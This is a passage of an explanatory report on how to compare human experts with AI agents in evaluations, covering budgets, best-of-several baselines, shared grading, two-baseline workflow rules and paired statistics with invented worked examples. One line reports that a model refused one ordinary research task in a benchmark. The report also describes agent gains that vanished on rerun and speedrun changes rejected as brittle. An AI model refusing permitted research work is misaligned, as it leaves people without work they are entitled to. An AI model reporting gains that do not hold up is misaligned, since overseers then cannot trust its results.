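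With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts. For people, this meant taking the best result from about four experts, so the comparison doesn't show what one person would achieve in 32 hours. Agents could also divide their hours among several runs.

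The two-hour result may slightly understate human performance. All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour scores presumably measure progress partway through. Someone with only two hours might have aimed for a quick improvement instead of preparing for a larger one.

The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models have overturned the eight-hour result. Kwa and colleagues counted a RE-Bench run as a pass if it reached the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which tabulates METR's later runs, lists pass rates of 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the rise could come from newer models training on the problems and the agents' logs, which Wijk and colleagues published. We also can't tell from these rates whether a new agent would beat the best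 of four experts, because the pass mark is an average score.

METR (2026) compared people and agents by dollars spent. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress, and above which people are the better value. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Agents then spent up to $10,000 per run trying to improve on a record from March 2026.

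People overtook GPT-5.5 at about $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at about $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. At METR's wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's time, although most of the agents' budget went on GPUs.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The human estimate also leaves out GPU costs, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. That omission probably matters little, because the two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or about $300 per record. The larger weakness is that METR never measured people working to a budget, and relied instead on what contributors remembered and a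 model's estimates.

### Twenty-four experts and a shared coding agent

*TasteVal*, the October 2026 benchmark of experimental judgement, measured people and models under the same limits on eight unpublished problems in AI research. The person or model describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on a single H100 GPU and reports the results. The coding agent isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it.

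Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking between experiments uses no GPU time. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and most models made six attempts per task.

*TasteVal* compares how much compute two attempts need to reach the weaker one's final score. If an expert needs all 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the tasks, and its multiplier was 2.25 when *TasteVal* scored everyone on only the other seven. Its average final score was 1.14, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, so its advantage was more in speed than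 in the quality of the final result.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the expert baseline.

The interval for Opus 5.5 doesn't reflect that another group of 24 experts might have done better or worse. *TasteVal* recalculated the multiplier many times with different random selections of tasks and model runs, but kept the experts' results fixed. The comparison with humans is also indirect. *TasteVal* measured Opus 5.5 against the earlier Opus 5.0, then converted the result to the human scale using models it could compare with both.

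The human experts may have needed more practice with the setup. An automated monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions per human attempt, compared with 0.5 per Opus 5.5 attempt, mostly because the experts' descriptions were too vague. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten. Rejections used no GPU time, so they didn't reduce the experts' main budget, but a practice task would have let the experts learn the rules before the measured attempt.

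Although computing was equal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, both including GPU time and the coding agent. At the experts' average wage of $119 an hour, the model's attempt cost as much as 2.4 hours of a person's time. On the four tasks for which *TasteVal* plots scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the best person for less money throughout. People did not overtake it at any budget in the measured range, although they had overtaken Opus 4.8 in METR's test.

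These tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, which most research lacks. When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people who had the same information.

Because everyone used the coding agent, *TasteVal* isolates skill at directing experiments. It can't show how well these experts would have done writing their own code, or how much the coding agent helped them.

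### When the people also use an AI agent

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave people even more help by letting them use Claude Code, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. In each of the seven tasks, the builder has to question a simulated customer to find out what a business needs, then make a working AI agent for it, such as one that checks supplier invoices. Two people who hadn't written the task attempted each one, with a soft limit of four hours.

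The machine arm used the same model in a harness called AppSci-Agent, with a three-hour limit. The same tests were used to score the work from every arm, and the table shows these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Better human attempt | Average of two people | Average of three agent builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
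| Compliance review | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Questions on customer data | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

This is a useful comparison between a person directing a model and a harness directing the same model. The people discovered 83% of the customer's requirements, while Opus 4.8 discovered 59%, so better questions may explain part of their lead. But the comparison has no human-only arm, because everyone worked with AI. If someone scores 0.6 with Claude Code, we can't tell whether they would have scored 0.5 or 0.1 alone.

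The comparison also doesn't isolate the person's contribution, because the two arms used different harnesses. With a newer model, Opus 5, and instructions to test and improve its work, Claude Code scored 59.1% on the benchmark's main measure and AppSci-Agent scored 44.7%. Some of the people's advantage over the agent could therefore come from Claude Code. The agent's average also covers only successful builds, which makes the agent look more reliable than it was.

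### The best expert or the average one

Across the seven tasks, the agent averages 0.54 and the people average 0.58. If we take the better of the two human attempts on each task, the human score rises to 0.66, and the gap grows from about 4 points to 12. The agent beats the human average on three tasks but beats the better human attempt only on slides.

*TasteVal* compared each model's average score with the best expert attempt on each task. Experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This comparison favours the experts, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert was probably larger than its lead over the baseline.

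Using the best expert's score makes sense for testing whether a model can outdo the strongest people available. It also keeps someone who was tired or poorly suited to the task from lowering the human score. But a company that plans to hire one researcher can't choose the best of three after seeing the results, so it needs the average score. If the evaluators pick the best attempt by its final test score, they also give the human arm a perfect selector, the problem described in earlier sections.

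If the human baseline is the best of several attempts, its cost must include all of them. In *TasteVal*, three expert attempts cost about $27,000, almost 100 times as much as one run of Opus 5.5. The usual figure, that a run costs one-thirtieth as much as an expert attempt, compares single attempts.

A fairer design compares averages with averages, or the best of three with the best of three. It chooses the best using only information available before the final grading. A study can report both comparisons, along with every individual human score.

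### Cases where people had the larger budget

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (joelbkr blog, 2026), METR's Joel Becker collected cases where agents had far fewer resources than people. In PaperBench, OpenAI's test of replicating 20 machine-learning papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent. But the people had four times as long, and their score was the best of three attempts. Becker thinks the agents' shorter time limit may have been reasonable in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but he expects newer models to make good use of more time.

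The other two cases have no matched human arm. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to train a basic language model for a particular test. The only human comparison is with the versions the models' developers released, which cost orders of magnitude more to make. Some agents stopped after two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning problems and estimates that a person would need a few hours for each. That would cost hundreds of dollars per problem, while the agents spent at most a few dollars per run.

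Becker suggests letting an agent continue until its score stops rising or until it has spent more than a person would cost. This rule is sound, but agents that stop early also need to be prompted to continue. METR's harness for the speedrun prompted agents to keep working until they had used a large token allowance. Another option is to start fresh runs until the budget is spent, provided that the grader isn't used to choose among the results. The size of the gain on these benchmarks is still a prediction. The longer runs in PostTrainBench may have scored higher partly because the better agents chose to work longer.

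### Human work needs the same grader

Human answers can be wrong too. Becker describes an earlier study, led by Parker Whitfill, of code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The changes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected many of them. Becker had expected the finding to be "most", but the study's title uses "many" because maintainers also reject a good share of human-written changes, and the researchers adjusted for this.

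Measuring the human acceptance rate instead of assuming it is 100% can greatly reduce the gap between an agent and people. Suppose maintainers accept 40% of an agent's changes and 70% of people's changes. The gap is 30 points, compared with 60 points under the assumed rate.

METR's speedrun comparison has a similar weakness. Its main horizons count the agents' full speedup, including changes that the contest's maintainer rejected, while the human records had already passed the contest's review. The maintainer reviewed the changes behind the two best agents' gains and judged about 70% of them worth accepting. Those changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some of the others as brittle, for example because they worked only when training ended very near the exact target. Counting only the acceptable changes would lower the agents' horizons.

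The evaluators should remove anything that shows who produced the work, then have the same graders score the human and agent work in a single random order. If they rerun an agent's solution to check that its gain is real, they should rerun the human solutions too, because people can also score well by luck, especially when the study keeps only the best score.

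## Measuring what a person adds to an agent's work

Evaluators need to compare the human-extension arm, in which a person builds on the agent's output, with both the human-only arm and the agent alone, because outperforming one doesn't imply outperforming the other.

Suppose a company's staff solve 50% of a set of tasks alone, the agent solves 70% alone, and staff who start from the agent's output solve 60%. If the company only compares staff with and without the agent, it sees a 10-point gain, but it would have done 10 points better by using the agent's answers unchanged. If staff instead solve 70% alone and the agent solves 50%, staff improve the agent's work by 10 points but would have done 10 points better working alone.

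Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, turn this into a rule for deciding whether to keep a workflow that combines a person and an agent. The workflow has to pass both of these tests:

T − H > δ_H and T − A > δ_A

T, H and A are the average scores of the combined workflow, the person alone and the agent alone. Each δ is the smallest improvement over the corresponding baseline, H or A, that would justify keeping the workflow. If both are zero, the workflow only has to beat the person alone and the agent alone.

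### Assigning people and tasks

Evaluators should assign tasks to arms at random, so that nobody can put the easy ones in the arm they favour. Each task should go to different people in the two arms, because someone who has read the agent's solution can't then attempt that task unaided. Each person can still work in both arms on different tasks, which keeps one arm from getting all the stronger people.

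*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test 45 programmers. Each did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant Copilot. The researchers rotated the problems among programmers so that each problem appeared equally often with and without Copilot.

Some fields have too few experts to use different people for each condition, so the same person may have to do a task twice, with a washout period in between that is long enough for them to forget the details. This works better for routine cases than for a memorable proof. Half the people should start unaided and half with the agent, and the evaluators should check whether second attempts score higher regardless of which condition came first.

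Timing in the extension arm should start when the person opens the agent's output and include reading, checking and failed repairs. If someone spends three hours finding a fatal flaw in the agent's proof and then writes a new one, those three hours should be included in the human time recorded for that arm. The person should also receive whatever the agent produced, good or bad, because evaluators who forward only the promising drafts have already done some of the checking.

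A study that compares two ways of working with AI still needs person-only and agent-only baselines. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), 32 people each did two similar tasks. The AI ran one task and asked the person for input, and the person led the other. Both tasks used the same model and the same limits on time and turns. This is a sound test of who should lead, but without those baselines it can't show whether either arrangement was better than the person or the agent working alone.

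### Matching the total cost

The extension arm uses both an agent run and a person's time, so the other arms need the same total budget. The agent's cost converts into extra time for the human-only arm:

extra minutes = 60 × cost of the agent run / hourly cost of the person

At $100 an hour for a person's work, the cost of a $40 agent run would pay for 24 more minutes of human time. If people spend two hours on average extending the agent's output, the whole workflow costs $240 per task, and each arm of the comparison gets that budget.

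| Arm | What $240 buys |
|---|---|
| Human extension | One $40 agent run and two hours of a person's time |
| Human-only | Two hours and 24 minutes of a person's time |
| Agent continues | The same run plus $200 more of computing, such as five further runs |

It is easy to forget the arm in which the agent keeps running on the money that would have paid the person. Grading the agent's untouched output shows how much the person improved it, but not whether the agent could have improved it as much for the same money. Suppose, with invented scores, that the untouched output scores 45%, the continued agent 58% and the human extension 65%. The person raised the score by 20 points, but spending the same money on more computing would have raised it by 13, so paying the person gained 7 points more.

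The fixed verifier can choose the continued agent's final answer. People in the human-only arm should know about their extra minutes from the start so they can plan how to use them.

### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

Khosravi and Huo applied the two-baseline rule to two published studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support. The data also included the model's own predictions, so each case had scores for the clinician alone, the model alone and the clinician with AI support. One study used chest X-rays and the other images of possible melanomas. Together they cover six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician judging one case.

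Each clinician or model gave a probability p that the answer was yes. The score was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the true answer was yes and 0 if it was no. If the true answer was yes, a probability of 80% scores 0.96 and a probability of 30% scores 0.51. The table gives the average differences in this score, with standard errors in brackets.

| Setting | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone |
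|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

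In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. In two settings where the readers had the patient's history, the gain over clinicians alone was small enough to be noise. Assisted clinicians scored below the model by at least 1.9 standard errors in every setting.

The absolute values of the two numbers in each row add up to the gap between the clinician and the model. In the first melanoma setting, the gap is 0.104, and AI support closed 80% of it. In the X-ray settings, AI support closed between 14% and 43% of the gap. On average, the clinicians would therefore have scored higher by copying the model's probability.

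This doesn't settle whether a hospital should use the model alone. The score measures the quality of probabilities and leaves out what happens to patients afterwards. Khosravi and Huo warn that a workflow can pass a test on one outcome and still be unsuitable on grounds of safety or fairness. Both sources were reader studies rather than studies of working clinics. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, so their judgement in one condition may have affected a later one.

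For contrast, Khosravi and Huo cite the *CentaurEval* results, where programmers using Copilot did better than either programmers or Copilot alone. Programmers solved 17 of 90 tasks (18.89%) alone and 28 of 90 (31.11%) with Copilot. Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4 without a person solved 3 of 450 (0.67%).

The agent alone used 0.5 million tokens per task, while the programmers with Copilot used 2.2 million. Luo and colleagues also gave the agent ten attempts per task, or about 5 million tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed. It still solved only 3.11% of tasks. Ten attempts probably cost less than the programmers' work with Copilot, though. The programmers spent about 47 minutes per task. At an illustrative $100 an hour and $10 per million tokens, their time and tokens would cost about $100, enough for 20 agent attempts. Doubling the attempts is unlikely to close the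 28-point gap.

The bigger caveat is that Luo and colleagues chose tasks that favor a person working with an agent. They accepted a problem only if their baseline agent solved at most 5% of its test versions and every other model they tried solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down people without AI. The benchmark therefore shows that a person and an agent together can beat either one alone, but not how often they do on ordinary work. The agents tested date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues point out that better ones may come to solve some of these tasks alone.

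The clinical and coding results fit a pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which Tang and colleagues took as their starting point. It found that working together tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone, and often hurt when the AI did better.

### Choosing which tasks to replay

Once a workflow is in use, an organisation sees only the combined result. To learn what the person or the agent would have done alone, it has to replay the task, and a human replay may take hours of an expert's time. Khosravi and Huo developed TEAM-DESIGN, a rule for allocating a limited replay budget. It gives each task a probability of a human-only replay and a probability of an agent-only replay, and the organisation then uses these probabilities to select replays at random.

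The rule needs a pilot, a small separate set of tasks on which the organisation runs all three arms. For each baseline, the replay probability q is:

q = √( λ × s / (η × d² × c) )

- s is how hard the baseline's result is to predict from what the organisation already knows about the task, such as its running time or failed tests. It is the expected squared error of the prediction.
- d is the distance between the workflow's estimated gain over that baseline and the gain required, plus a small adjustment that stops d² from reaching zero.
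- c is the cost of the replay.
- λ divides attention between the two comparisons. The two λ values add up to 1, and a computer search picks the split that makes the harder comparison as easy as possible to settle.
- η is the same for both baselines, and the search adjusts it until the expected spending equals the budget.

If q exceeds 1, the task always gets the replay. A minimum probability gives every task some chance of a replay.

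The organisation should replay more often when it can't predict the result, when the comparison is close, and when the replay costs less. Replay frequency falls with the square root of cost, so a replay that costs five times as much happens about 45% as often, other things being equal. If people working alone pass one group of tasks 50% of the time and another group 95% of the time, s is 0.25 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so the first group gets about 2.3 times as many human replays per task.

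Selective replay would distort a simple average, so each task gets a corrected estimate of the workflow's gain:

estimated gain = T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m)

Here T is the workflow's result on the task, m is the baseline's predicted result, and Y is its actual result. R is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the workflow succeeds, the predicted chance that a person alone would succeed is 0.6, and q is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimate is 0.4. With one, it is −1.6 if the person succeeds and 3.4 if the person fails. An estimate for one task can be far from the true gain, but the average is right even when the prediction is wrong. If people would in fact succeed 80% of the time on such tasks, the average is 0.2, which is the true gain.

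The organisation keeps the workflow only if the lower 95% confidence limit for each gain is above its required level. Since both have to pass, making two comparisons doesn't raise the chance of a false claim above 5% in large samples.

Khosravi and Huo simulated 3,000 tasks per trial and compared their rule with Neyman allocation, a classical method that accounts for predictability and cost but not for how close each comparison is. The table shows how often each method led to the conclusion that the workflow beat both baselines.

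| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman | Equal replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder than the other | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| One harder, human replay costs five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| No real gain over the person, so every "yes" is false | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

TEAM-DESIGN does worse when the two comparisons are about equally hard, because there is no imbalance to exploit and a noisy pilot can lead it to put too much of the budget on one side. When a human replay costs ten times as much as an agent replay, TEAM-DESIGN barely beats Neyman (37.6% against 37.0%). With only 1,000 tasks, all the methods rarely settled the question, and equal replay did slightly better than TEAM-DESIGN and Neyman.

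A test based on the chest X-ray data gave a mixed result. Khosravi and Huo shifted the average scores so that the workflow beat the model by only about 0.010. With a fifth of the full replay budget, the typical error in estimating that gain was 0.0104 with their rule, TEAM-DESIGN, and 0.0157 with Neyman. Even the smaller error was about as large as the gain, so the decision was still close to a guess. When they varied the budget and the minimum replay probability, Neyman reached the right decision more often in 25 of 36 comparisons, and TEAM-DESIGN in 10.

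The pilot also requires extra runs that the replay budget doesn't include. The main simulations ran both baselines on 500 pilot tasks, or 1,000 extra runs, to guide about 1,200 replays. That may be worthwhile for a company that can reuse the pilot across many thousands of tasks. A study with 50 tasks should run every arm on all of them instead.

### Trials of people with and without AI

Randomized trials of AI assistance usually have a human-only arm but no agent-only arm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

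The trial matched the two groups closely. Both had the same four-hour sessions, and nobody was allowed to study the subject at home. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the samples received them in mixed batches and didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also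 got further, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The study by Hong and colleagues had no model-only arm, and a language model can't do lab work itself. The nearest substitute would be a skilled technician who follows the model's instructions exactly. That arm would help separate bad advice from good advice that novices couldn't carry out. Bad advice was part of the problem, since the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks.

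The third arm, in which the model works alone, is easy to add for biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Without the model-only arm, the study would have looked like a clear success for combining novices with models. The written and multiple-choice results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models.

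METR's 2025 trial with software developers also lacked an agent-only arm. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results with a warning that they are unreliable (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (interval 15% less to 9% more).

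The main problem was who took part and which tasks they offered. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a study can understate how much time AI saves. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves 15 of 40 hours, or 37.5%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 3 of 24 hours, or 12.5%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

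Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had barred AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, which a comparison of times doesn't capture.

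METR is considering fixed tasks, shorter and more intensive experiments, and higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks but make recruitment harder. None of these changes would show whether the developers were still needed. Testing that would require an agent to attempt the same tasks from their written descriptions and the projects' maintainers to judge the results.

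### A theorem that grew from an agent's proof

Erdős problem 1051 asks whether the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational if the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow fast enough. The agent Aletheia solved it while screening 700 Erdős problems. Five mathematicians then developed a more general theorem, published by Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*.

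Feng and colleagues describe the work in a "human-AI interaction card", a short record of who contributed what and in which order:

1. A person gave Aletheia the original problem, and Aletheia returned a correct solution.
2. The mathematicians stated and proved a version with longer products of neighbouring terms, then asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".
3. Deep Think proposed giving each term in the product its own exponent, with an argument that fell short of a proof.
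4. The mathematicians relaxed the growth condition, proved the theorem rigorously and found examples showing that the result was the best possible.

The card can't show what would have happened without one of the contributors, so it doesn't justify crediting Aletheia with the starting point, Deep Think with one idea and the mathematicians with the rest. The mathematicians might have solved the original problem quickly if someone had pointed it out to them, or they might never have looked at it. Nobody ran a human-only arm, and the five mathematicians can't provide one now because they know the answer.

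Feng and colleagues later tried Deep Think on the prompts from this project. They judged that it "essentially succeeded", although the exchange had been too messy to repeat exactly. The test compares two AI systems and doesn't measure what the people added, because the prompts reflected the mathematicians' choices about what to ask.

A human-only arm wouldn't show how to divide the credit between the people and the agent either. Suppose that similar projects succeed 10% of the time with people alone, 20% with the agent alone and 60% with both. Adding the agent to the people raises the success rate by 50 points, and adding the people to the agent raises it by 40. These gains add up to 90 points, more than the 60% success rate with both, because each gain includes the successes that needed both. The two gains are still useful for deciding whether to involve the agent or the people in the next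 project.

Measuring those differences would take many problems. Evaluators could pick agent solutions at random and give the problem behind each one to two teams of mathematicians who hadn't seen it. One team would also get the agent's solution, while the other would get extra time costing as much as the agent's run. In a third arm, the agent would continue alone. Independent experts would judge all the resulting theorems without knowing which arm produced them.

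For a single discovery, records are the best substitute for a matched baseline. Feng and colleagues publish the raw prompts and outputs with their cards, so readers can check who first stated an idea. They also classify papers as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous, and call this one collaborative. These labels describe contributions to the final mathematics, which may not show what led to the discovery. If a conversation with an AI leads someone to a key idea but supplies no mathematics, they label the paper primarily human, even though the research might never have happened without the AI.

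The card for the 1051 paper doesn't list the hours each step took, the computing costs or any failed attempts. With these, readers could compare the project's time and expense with those of other work. Drafts saved before and after each human change would also let experts grade the agent's part separately.

Chat logs alone can miss what people do with an agent's output. For *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), 50 professionals recorded their screens for 115 hours while working with AI on their own projects. Annotators labelled 692 responses to AI outputs and found that people used 65.9% of the outputs as they were, changed 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Many of these decisions took place in other software, such as when an architect redrew an AI floor plan in a design program. The percentages show how often people intervened, but an output that someone used unchanged may still have been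 wrong, or no better than what they would have produced themselves.

For judgements that end in a number or a verdict, a record can include a partial human-only baseline. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants write down their own estimate before seeing the model's output, and then record their final conclusion. Grading the first estimate, the model's output and the final conclusion would give scores for the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same case. The first estimate is only a rough baseline, because someone who expects help may put less effort into it. Writing it down can also change the final conclusion, since people may cling to a mistaken first answer. Huang and colleagues haven't tested whether their procedure improves judgement.

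## Analysing the contrasts, with a complete worked study

The analysis starts from one file with a row for every attempt, recording the task, the arm, the run, the person (if any), the cost and the grade. An invented study shows how to analyse it.

A team has built a data-analysis agent with a revision loop and a fixed verifier. The team runs five machine arms on 200 tasks, with a budget of 100,000 tokens per task for every arm except the single run. It then randomly selects 60 of those tasks for human analysts. Twelve analysts each do five tasks alone and five others starting from the agent's output. Analysts working alone get extra time that costs as much as the agent's run. The agent-only result is the feedback arm's output on the same 60 tasks.

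| Arm | Tasks | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Repeated attempts | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Fixed-verifier selection | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Blind refinement | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| Refinement with feedback | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| Agent-only | 60 | 35 | 58.3% |
| Human-only | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Human extension | 60 | 42 | 70% |

The team would like to announce that its workflow raised the score from 40% to 70%.

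### Naming the primary contrasts

Leaving out agent-only, which reuses the feedback arm's output, the other seven arms form 21 pairs. Even if no arm were better than any other, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about one of the 21 on average. A team that looks at all the results first can make up an explanation for whichever one stands out.

So the team writes down four primary claims before any arm runs:

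1. Repeated attempts beat a single run.
2. Blind refinement beats repeated attempts.
3. Refinement with feedback beats blind refinement.
4. Human extension beats both human-only and agent-only.

For each claim, it also records the statistical method and the smallest gain that would matter. It can still report other comparisons, labelled as secondary.

### Pairing by task

The two refinement arms attempted the same 200 tasks. Both solved 84 and both failed 72, so those 156 tasks don't favour either arm. The other 44 are discordant, which means only one arm solved them. The feedback arm solved 32 of these and the blind arm solved 12.

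Let b be the number of tasks that only the first arm solved, c the number that only the second arm solved, and n the total number of tasks. Then:

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the difference. Here the difference is 20/200, or 10 points, and the standard error is √42/200, or 3.24 points. The interval therefore runs from 3.6 to 16.4 points.

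If the team had only the two totals, 116 and 96, it would have to treat the arms as if they had attempted different tasks, and the interval would run from 0.3 to 19.7. Pairing narrows the interval because both arms tend to fail the same hard tasks, and that shared difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. In the median case, the unpaired method needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

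For graded scores, the team would subtract one arm's score from the other's on each task, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error of the mean difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this paired difference and its confidence interval alongside the separate scores.

The table repeats the calculation for the other contrasts, using invented discordant counts. Each p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one shown if each discordant task were decided by a fair coin toss.

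| Contrast | Only the first arm solved | Only the second arm solved | Difference in points | 95% interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts minus single run | 30 | 10 | +10.0 | 4.0 to 16.0 | 0.002 |
| Blind refinement minus repeated attempts | 18 | 22 | −2.0 | −8.2 to 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Feedback minus blind refinement | 32 | 12 | +10.0 | 3.6 to 16.4 | 0.004 |
| Extension minus human-only | 15 | 6 | +15.0 | 0.5 to 29.5 | 0.08 |
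| Extension minus agent-only | 13 | 6 | +11.7 | −2.3 to 25.6 | 0.17 |
| Secondary: selection minus repeated attempts | 24 | 14 | +5.0 | −1.0 to 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Secondary: feedback minus selection | 23 | 17 | +3.0 | −3.2 to 9.2 | 0.43 |

Analysts who started from the agent's output solved seven more tasks than the agent did alone, but the interval for this difference includes zero, so the study hasn't established that the analysts add anything.

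### When sixty tasks are too few for the usual formula

The comparison with human-only is borderline. Its interval just excludes zero, but the exact p-value is 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is less accurate when only 21 tasks are discordant. Kotawala found a similar conflict on a much larger benchmark, where two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gave 0.054.

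On small task sets, the approximate intervals tend to be too narrow. In simulations of single-model scores, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the tasks, isn't a safe alternative. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, based on simulated evaluations of that size.

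The Bonett–Price interval, an alternative for small paired samples, adds one to each discordant count and two to the number of tasks before applying the same kind of formula. For extension against human-only, it gives −0.2 to 29.2 points. The agent probably helped these analysts, but different outcomes on one or two tasks could change whether the result is significant. The team should have named its method in advance, because the choice of method also determines whether this result counts as significant.

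### Repeated runs

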